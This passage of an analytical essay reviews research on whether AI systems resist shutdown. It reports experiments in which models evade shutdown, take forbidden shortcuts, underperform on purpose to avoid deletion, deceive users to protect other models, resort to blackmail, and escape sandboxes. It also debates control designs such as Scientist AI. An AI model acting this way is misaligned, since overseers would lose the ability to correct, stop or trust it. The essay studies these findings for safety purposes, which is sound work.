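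It is hard to believe that a friendlier tone left the models unable to tell that someone who asks a medical question wants a correct answer. More likely, the retraining changed how they used what they knew. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it measured the models' answers and not their grasp of what users wanted. It does show that training meant to change only a model's manner can make it stop giving right answers it was able to give before. That fits Russell's distinction better than the idea that a machine that understands what we want will do it, though the harm is far smaller than anything in his examples.

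Mitchell would probably resist this reading. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she argued that language models may not understand us as humans do, even when they seem to, and that they have no "self-generated desires or motivations". She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that prominent people wrongly describe AI systems as "devious" and "scheming", and that politicians believe them and make policy accordingly. She is right that a model can fabricate data without a devious motive. But Russell's argument doesn't assume such a motive either, since the coffee robot in his example has no feelings about people.

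Her essay is hard to reconcile with her 2019 article. The essay describes systems that excel at advanced mathematics but fail in bizarre ways, and that refuse dangerous requests until someone rewords them cleverly. If that description is right, machines have become very capable without the common sense and social judgement that she expected general intelligence to bring. She could answer that these machines are not generally intelligent, but then her argument offers no reassurance about the machines companies are building.

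### Putting the understanding to use

At another Munk debate, in 2023, Mitchell called the story of the murderous climate machine an example of "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, an essay responding to her, traces the phrase to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore in 2012 or earlier. It rejects her conclusion on the grounds that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. It also argues that Russell's side missed something.

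Many early writers on AI risk assumed that a machine might become superintelligent very suddenly. Its designers would then have to set its goals before it understood much, and could not make use of what it came to understand later. Neural networks have turned out to learn more gradually, so engineers can pause training when a system has a fair grasp of human concepts but is not yet dangerous, and then train it to act on those concepts. Training on human feedback roughly follows this approach. The model can generalise from a limited number of judgements because it has already learned from text what politeness or cruelty is.

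Loosemore had reached a similar view. He thought that a machine would not automatically do what people meant, but that designers could plausibly build one to infer people's intentions and check with them before doing something they were likely to object to. That is close to Russell's proposal, and Mitchell's point is useful to him because designers have to spell out less when a machine understands people better.

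Russell told Pinker that his proposal still had a serious gap. People's preferences can change, so a machine that aims to satisfy them might alter them to make them easier to satisfy. The climate machine that counts acceptance could raise its score from 72 to 80 by persuading the remaining tenth of the population, either honestly or through manipulation. Russell said that nobody yet knew how to distinguish reasonable from unreasonable influence.

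The essay on dumb superintelligence also concedes that its approach would align a machine only loosely, and that the alignment might not last as the machine kept learning. The Oxford experiment gives a small example of the second problem. The five models had already been trained to be useful to people, and they became less truthful after further training intended to make them sound kinder.

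## Do AI systems now resist being shut down?

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Since then, companies have connected language models to email, files and other software, and sold the results as AI agents. A person gives an agent a task, and the agent chooses its own steps. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations increasingly let agents schedule work, update customer records and edit files.

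An agent like this can meet two of the three conditions for resisting shutdown. It can learn that someone is about to switch it off, and it may be able to prevent it. The third condition, choosing actions by their expected effect on an objective, is harder to check because a language model has no written objective to inspect. Researchers have therefore put agents in situations where a shutdown interferes with something else and counted how often the agents allowed the shutdown.

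### A maths test with an interruption

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether a model would accept a shutdown before it had finished its work. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

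Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that the Claude and Gemini models, unlike some other models, accepted shutdown almost every time in Palisade's first trials. Russell had said that his coffee robot would "necessarily" disable the person. That may be true of an optimal policy in his toy model, but it is not true of every capable trained system.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models in advance to allow a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task left Grok 4 at 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when the instruction claimed priority over "literally any other instruction". (Chin gives a figure of about 90 percent for Grok 4 under strong instructions. The position of the instruction in the prompt also affects the rate, which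 may explain the difference.)

LeCun wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent such behaviour. Adding a sentence to the prompt is the closest most users can come to adding such a term. One sentence was nearly enough to prevent the behaviour in two of the three models, but with Grok 4 somebody had to notice that the sentence had failed and strengthen it twice.

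### Was the model just confused?

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained much of what Palisade had seen. The model had been told to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a thousand runs for each version of the instructions. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, requiring the model to accept the shutdown at its very next step.

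With no advance warning, Gemini allowed the shutdown 7 percent of the time. This rose to 84 percent when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, and to 100 percent when they also stated that the shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained what complying would involve. It stayed at 100 percent when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The same instructions worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model.

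The test also had a flaw, because a model could mistake the shutdown message for part of the puzzle. In most of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, its written reasoning included this possibility.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's last experiment is the most relevant to the 2019 dispute. They delayed the shutdown until the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. LeCun's first reply to Russell, that you can turn the robot off once it has brought the coffee, held true in this test.

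The results are good evidence against a survival instinct, but Russell's coffee robot doesn't have one either. It has a reason to stay on only while it has a job to finish, and these models behaved the same way. Schlatter and colleagues seem to agree about the cause, since they titled the 2026 version of their paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The ambiguity that Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe is a conflict between a task and an off switch, which nobody had settled in advance. A clear instruction settles it, but only if the person writing the instruction has foreseen the conflict.

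### Does usefulness make the difference?

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove the confusion by using ordinary office work and written policies. They tested how often an agent would take a shortcut that helped it finish a job, even when the rules forbade it. The seven jobs included submitting analyses before a virtual machine closed down and keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Some shortcuts kept a machine running or acquired resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, while others were just convenient breaches of policy.

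Ten models tried each job three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The rates for seven of the conditions work out as follows:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
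| The same, but success is critical and the agent faces permanent termination | 3 |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The difference between 17 and 1 is the best evidence in these experiments that agents pursue something because it is useful. The agents had permission to take the shortcut in both conditions, but they took it far more often when it helped with the job. The threat of termination made no difference, which is hard to explain if the agents were acting out stories about machines that fear death.

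Some results in the table also support LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Even when a forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish, agents took it in fewer than one run in five, though some of the others may have lacked the skill. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, also with the official route blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem. Both are simple safeguards of the kind LeCun had in mind, but with either one the models still took the shortcut about a fifth of the time.

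### What are the agents protecting?

Zhang and colleagues found that the threat of deletion did affect agents' behavior. They wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, give up computing power or report its own mistake. They tested 15 models on these scenarios, for a total of 6,944 runs. The agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

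That definition is broad. It includes protesting and then complying, as well as handing the decision back to the person, which made up 43 percent of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5. It is odd to count this against an agent, since the robot in Russell's off-switch game also leaves the decision to a person. Zhang and colleagues count it as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable. A stricter measure is the share of all runs in which an agent showed self-preservation and the outcome the person needed did not happen, which was about 18 percent.

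In the twelve systematically varied scenarios, this stricter figure fell from 24 to 12 percent when the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion. The share of runs in which an agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12 percent. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but if they were unrelated to the agents' actual motives, it is hard to see why only the first share would fall.

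Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in who would be harmed. In one pair, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately did badly in 5 percent of runs when the score had no consequences, and in 24 percent when a high score would get them replaced and deleted. Russell's coffee argument doesn't cover this case, because staying in service did not help the agent answer the questions, which was its task.

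In another pair of tests, however, a coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. In a third pair, agents resisted a budget cut slightly more often when it would remove an ordinary piece of software than when it would remove the agent. Much of what looks like self-preservation in these tests therefore seems to be reluctance to destroy something people need, which many employers would want in an assistant.

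The resistance was mostly undramatic. In 35 percent of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did. Some of these failures may be due to incompetence, such as ending a conversation too early. The rest look more like the quiet evasion Clark described than the robot in *Vanity Fair* that kills anyone who interferes with getting the coffee.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers about replacing an AI system changed with the role they were given. They showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, one slightly better than the other, and asked whether to switch to the better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Thirteen models contradicted themselves more than 40 percent of the time, opposing the switch as the system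 in use but supporting it as the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 3.5 percent of the time.

This bias may have little to do with survival. The models may be arguing for whichever side they are assigned, as a lawyer does for a client. Longer reasoning reduced the bias, from 77 percent in the ordinary version of one Qwen model to 33 percent in the version trained to reason. If the bias came from reasoning that survival was necessary to achieve some goal, one would expect more reasoning to strengthen it.

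### Protecting another model

Russell argues that a machine has a reason to protect itself. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would also protect another model. They gave eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. The test models learned about their past dealings with the other model, but peer preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026).

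All eight test models deceived the user or interfered with the shutdown to protect the other model. The highest rate was 99 percent, when the other model had been cooperative, but the behaviour also occurred when it had been uncooperative. The test models also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present.

The coffee argument does not predict this behavior, because saving a colleague did nothing for the assigned task and often conflicted with it. According to a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". In a partial replication, models protected a human employee from dismissal about as often as they protected an AI agent from shutdown. This result fits the second suggestion, as does the refusal of some agents to delete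 the clinic's notes.

### Stories about machines

Anthropic has argued that its models learned to resist shutdown from human text. In its 2025 experiments, models working with a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut them down, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) considers two possible sources of this behaviour. Rewards during later training might have encouraged it by accident, or the model might have picked it up earlier, from the text it first learned to predict. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

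To counter this, Anthropic trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of this material resembled the test. Stories can therefore change how a model responds to the threat of shutdown. They may not have caused the problem, though, because training can correct a behavior whatever its cause.

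LeCun and Zador argued that AI would have no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. If Anthropic is right, they were wrong for a reason Russell did not give, which is that language models can pick up the instinct from human writing without anyone deciding to build it in. People did go through natural selection, and they have also written decades of fiction about computers that refuse to be shut down.

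The most direct evidence on the rival idea, that reward training leads to instrumental behaviour, comes from OLMo-3, a small open model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tested the model on the same 76 prompts at 16 stages of training and measured the share of answers that endorsed actions such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. The share was 25 percent after the model had learned from worked examples and 38 percent after training on preferences between answers. It reached 46 percent early in the reward training, then fell to 12 percent by the end.

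The simple theory that more reward leads to more power-seeking can't explain the fall. But the rewards were for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding, where staying switched on or gaining resources helps little. Training an agent on projects that last weeks might have a different effect. The peak is also uncertain, because the two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at that stage.

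Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test. This supports LeCun's view that engineers can correct bad behaviour once they find it. Yet Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model, showed self-preservation in 61 percent of Zhang and colleagues' runs, mostly in the mild form of delay. Removing the worst response to a threat evidently does not remove all the others. Anthropic reports that training on scenarios close to the test can suppress blackmail on the test without improving behaviour elsewhere.

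### How far can we trust the tests?

Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about machines with a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. Her first example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account, on American television, of how GPT-4 tricked a human worker. She calls it "wildly misleading", citing the experiment's transcripts. Her warning about retellings is fair, and it applies to the blackmail story too. It has less force against comparisons such as 17 shortcuts with 1, where researchers changed one condition and counted the results. If models learn from scary stories, as Anthropic believes, the stories also reveal something about the models.

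Another worry is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said the situation was a test. These figures suggest that artificial tests may understate the problem. In their own experiment, however, telling agents they were being evaluated lowered the rate only from 68 to 60 percent.

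Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that this tells us much about whether future systems would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that Palisade's experiment involved no serious harm and used a single task, that the persistent resistance came mainly from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions could remove it.

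Thorstad's second and third reasons have weakened since he wrote in June. The November results from Zhang and colleagues cover 142 scenarios, and the highest rates come from Google and Anthropic models. Thorstad overreaches in suggesting that most of the results for the other twelve models might count against widespread resistance, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted at least 88 percent of the time until they were told not to resist. But his first reason still stands. An agent that stalls to save a clinic's notes might shut down at once if it learned that carrying on would kill people. No experiment described here tests that, so none establishes the catastrophe claim.

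Incidents outside the laboratory, such as the Hugging Face hack, don't fill the gap, because leaving a sandbox is different from resisting an off switch. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, which explain how an agent could get out but not why it would. He also said the agents were doing what people had asked, but Russell has made that complaint about machines since 2014. The incidents bear more on LeCun's confidence in safeguards than on Russell's claim about survival.

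### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The evidence so far suggests several causes. Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions explain most of the maths results. The usefulness of the shortcut explains much of what Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw. Neither explains why agents did badly on a quiz in order to avoid deletion, or why models protected one another. Imitation of people is the more natural explanation for both.

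Researchers could test this by training two models that differ in one respect. The first would learn from ordinary text, and the second from text without any stories or articles about machines that resist shutdown. Both would then get clear instructions that a shutdown takes priority over everything else. The researchers would vary whether staying on helped with the task, and whether the message about the shutdown was plain or dramatic. The explanations predict different results in two of the cases:

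| Explanation | Filtered model, plain message, staying on helps | Ordinary model, dramatic message, staying on is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the task | Resists | Complies |
| Imitation of human text | Complies | Resists |
| Unclear instructions | Complies | Complies |

The filtering would be imperfect, because a model could still learn about self-preservation from novels in which people run from danger. But resistance in the first case would mean that a model can arrive at the behaviour from the task alone, as Russell said, and that better stories might not solve the problem. This would be a concern because companies are training agents to take on longer tasks.

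## Did anyone change their mind?

Bengio and Hinton changed their minds. Bengio tried to reconcile LeCun and Russell in 2019 and now urges people who care about safety to quit the leading AI companies. Hinton took no part in the Facebook thread, but in 2023 he also began to warn about the technology he helped create. Russell has grown more alarmed. LeCun still calls an AI takeover science fiction, though his account of what makes a system safe has shifted.

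### What moved Bengio and Hinton

In October 2026 the newsletter Transformer published an open letter from Bengio to the researchers he had trained. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that for a long time he "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" that they were building something unsafe. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning that let him continue work he loved. He changed his mind when ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knew how to control.

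He had given The Hub much the same reason in June 2023, saying that recent advances had changed his mind. He said these were not even scientific advances, only the result of more computing power and more data. He already knew the argument about self-preservation, having asked LeCun in 2019 to answer Russell's version of it. He had also been reading a few AI safety papers for about a decade, according to a comment, apparently his own, under von Wendt's LessWrong forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

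Bengio credits ChatGPT with changing his mind, but he now makes Russell's argument. He told The Hub that for almost any goal "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation", the same point Russell makes with his coffee-fetching robot. Bengio then went further than Russell had with that example, arguing that a machine that needs to survive may need to control its surroundings, including people, and might do that by pleasing or fooling us. In his letter, he wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to "those who warned us much earlier", a group that includes Russell.

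Bengio also told The Hub that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because societies take decades to prepare, as they have with climate change. That is a good reason to worry, but it applied equally in 2019, so it doesn't explain why he changed his mind. The most likely explanation is the one in his letter, that the argument was easy to set aside when superhuman AI seemed far away. He is perhaps a little hard on himself, since he did say in the Facebook thread that it was not too early to start thinking about the problem. But a researcher can recommend safety work to others while continuing to build AI.

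His confession is not evidence of who is right, because motives can distort the views of either side. LeCun's company is selling an alternative to language models. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, raises money because people fear those models, and he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun, who had worked with him in Toronto in the 1980s, told The Hub that Hinton had had "some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier. Hinton had thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years off, and now thought it might be 20. Bengio mentioned another of Hinton's reasons, that computers can share what they learn far faster than people can. Neither reason is Russell's, but Hinton also argued for instrumental convergence that spring, saying that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon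 find that gaining control helped with most of them.

Four years after the Facebook thread, LeCun was still answering the easiest version of the argument. He said he disagreed with Hinton because he did not believe that an intelligent system would necessarily dominate, and he again cited orangutans. Hinton's point about control did not depend on a machine wanting to dominate.

### The Munk Debate of 2023

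On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI, debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed and 33 percent did not, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers emailed ballots to ticket holders. Von Wendt first reported 61 to 39, but a commenter later gave an updated count of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

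That swing is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The count would also have been 64 to 36 if nobody had changed sides but 60 percent of the opponents had returned their ballots and only 53 percent of the supporters had. Nearly two thirds of those who voted agreed with the losing team.

Instrumental convergence came up, but nobody argued it through. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary, describes what was evidently Bengio's opening statement, on the danger of machines with self-preservation goals taking control of our environment. The reply, in terms familiar from LeCun, was that the desire to dominate has no link to intelligence. Von Wendt, who supported the motion, thought Bengio and Tegmark should have explained instrumental goals at the start and returned to them whenever their opponents said a superintelligence would have no reason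 to do harm. He was probably right, because without that explanation an audience hears one side predict that machines will want power and the other deny it, and has no way to choose between them.

Bengio had put his main emphasis on misuse. When The Hub asked him before the debate for the one idea he wanted people to take away, he said that somebody would almost certainly misuse a very powerful and widely available AI, through malice or misunderstanding. LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. That example favours his argument because a filter that misses one post in a hundred is still useful, whereas a defence against engineered diseases that failed as often would be a disaster.

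LeCun and Mitchell agreed on the motion but on little else. Von Wendt's table of their positions lists LeCun as accepting that superhuman AI could arrive in the foreseeable future and trusting engineers to make it docile. Mitchell denied that it was coming and held that AI has no will of its own. She told The Hub that today's systems "don't want anything", that only people with bad intentions could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and that society has layers of institutions to absorb such shocks. She took the same position in her 2026 writing on machines without desires.

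LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark gave as one in 100 million, while Tegmark's own estimate was above 10 percent. Von Wendt at first attributed an estimate of 10 to 50 percent to Bengio, but the comment apparently by Bengio corrected this. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

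In one exchange that showed a real difference, LeCun described how he would make AI safe, and an opponent (the summary does not name the speaker) replied that anyone who proposes a solution admits there is a problem. In the same speech, the opponent compared AI companies with fossil fuel companies that hid the damage they were doing. A commenter on von Wendt's post credits Bengio with the oil company example. If that is right, Bengio was using the comparison that Russell had used against LeCun in 2019.

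LeCun could fairly answer that a danger is not much of a threat if engineers will deal with it. But his favourite comparison, the turbojet, supports Bengio's argument just as well. Flying is safe because engineers and regulators assume that planes will crash without a lot of work to prevent it.

### Should an AI have goals at all?

LeCun and Bengio are now developing competing solutions to the problem they discussed in 2019. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on an honest system called Scientist AI. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that it would attach probabilities to its answers and have no goals of its own. Bengio expects such a system to be much less prone to deception, and the work has made him more optimistic.

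The following month, Bengio presented the idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, and LeCun attacked it in a post, which a blogger copied into *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," LeCun wrote. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but he thought this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" whose text they learned from. His remedy was his own objective-driven AI, which he called "the exact opposite" of Bengio's.

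LeCun's claim about usefulness depends on what "objective" means. Engineers train a weather model to make its forecasts as accurate as possible, so it has an objective in that sense. Scientist AI would have the same kind of objective. If he meant that a useful system needs a goal about how the world should turn out, the weather model is a counterexample, because it is very useful and has no goal of changing the weather.

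Still, an AI that only makes predictions can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, but a 95 percent chance if a trusted AI announces that it will fail, because depositors will panic. The AI would be right 90 percent of the time if it predicted survival and 95 percent of the time if it predicted failure. A system that chose its announcements for accuracy would therefore predict failure and probably cause it, even though its only goal was to be correct. Bengio's condition that the system must not optimise for outcomes would rule this out, but engineers have to make sure that training meets it.

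LeCun has said that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives. This is a change from 2019, when he cited much the same feature of AI systems to reassure Russell.

LeCun's claim that language models have no objectives is only half true of current models, as Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay from September 2026. The claim fits a model that has only learned to imitate human text, but a model that has also been trained with rewards behaves as if rewards were still coming.

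Bengio adds that the goals a model picks up in this way are often vague or unstated, because human raters reward whatever they like without saying what it is. He also applies Russell's point to current systems, calling survival and control "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". Like Anthropic, he suspects that human writing plays a part too. Mitchell has complained that people describe AI as scheming, and Bengio is careful to explain that he says a system "seeks" something in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight.

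LeCun and Bengio agree on more than LeCun's post suggests. Both think language models are unsafe partly because nobody specified the models' goals. LeCun would replace these hidden goals with explicit ones, while Bengio would do without goals as far as possible. Russell's argument supports Bengio's approach here, because a machine with an explicit goal has as much reason to stay switched on as one with a hidden goal.

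But customers want AI that does things, and Bengio has partly accommodated them. In April he told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, about new research that he believes can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The simplest way would be to ask the predictor which plan is most likely to work and carry it out. In the coffee model with a 5 percent chance of shutdown, going straight for the coffee succeeds 95 percent of the time, and disabling the person first always succeeds, so an honest predictor would answer that disabling the person is most likely to work. Somebody would also have to ask it how likely each plan is to hurt people, and reject the dangerous ones.

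That amounts to a guardrail, much like LeCun's. The advantage of Bengio's version is that its predictor has no stake in the plan, and so no incentive to distort its answer about the harm. Critics told Wiblin's listeners that the design might be less solid in practice than on paper and might arrive too late to matter.

### LeCun and Russell in 2026

LeCun said in a Fortune interview on 1 October that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He blamed effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in the field, for "paranoia" inside the AI companies. Some people in AI safety may well have an agenda, but that does not weaken Russell's argument.

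He gave better reasons in Seoul on 12 October. According to 박, he said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He also said that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine can suddenly appear and take over.

LeCun's exception for software is a large one, because an AI that is good at software can break into computers, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face in July. His point about gradual progress is stronger. Gradual progress gives engineers time to find faults while they are still small, though that only helps if engineers look for the faults and fix them before the next system is ready. LeCun also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which seems to conflict with his February view that such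 models are intrinsically unsafe. Perhaps he thinks they are unsafe in principle but too limited for that to matter much.

LeCun and Bengio described those incidents differently. LeCun said that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, Bengio said that they had acted "against instructions" and had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks they had been set. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agent that breaks the rules to finish its task, as Russell's coffee robot does, is obeying one instruction and ignoring another.

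Russell's recent statements are more about governments than about robots. At the Delhi summit in February, he said that allowing private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). In 2020 he had told Pinker that he expected early warnings followed by a sensible response, and he now seems less confident about the response. His argument about fixed objectives has not changed since his 2019 exchange with LeCun.

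The AI progress that changed Bengio's mind should also matter to Etzioni and Ng, because both had based their lack of concern on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Zador and Rossi had less to retract, since both had accepted in 2019 that value alignment was an unsolved problem.

### Should safety researchers leave?

In his letter, Bengio asks safety-minded researchers to leave the companies that build the most capable models. He argues that safety work inside these companies does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and the similar argument each American company makes about its competitors. He also doubts that governments will regulate the companies in time.

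Bengio concedes that researchers who stay at AI companies have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best argument against his advice to leave. A researcher who leaves can no longer test an unreleased model or object to its release, and a less cautious person may take the job. But a company finds it harder to build anything when skilled people refuse to work there. Which consideration matters more depends on whether managers listen to their cautious staff, and Bengio thinks they do not listen enough. He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches to the Security Council very similar to his own, and complains that they have not acted accordingly. He also has an interest in the answer, since his letter says that LawZero needs "people like you".

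Bengio has not relied on resignations alone. On 13 October Nichols (2026) reported, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that he and Hinton had signed an open letter calling for the regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public. Bengio is hopeful about his own design for AI that stays under human control, and wrote in October that he had "never been more confident" of a path to it. But he is frightened by how fast other people are building AI, and warned about this in November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.
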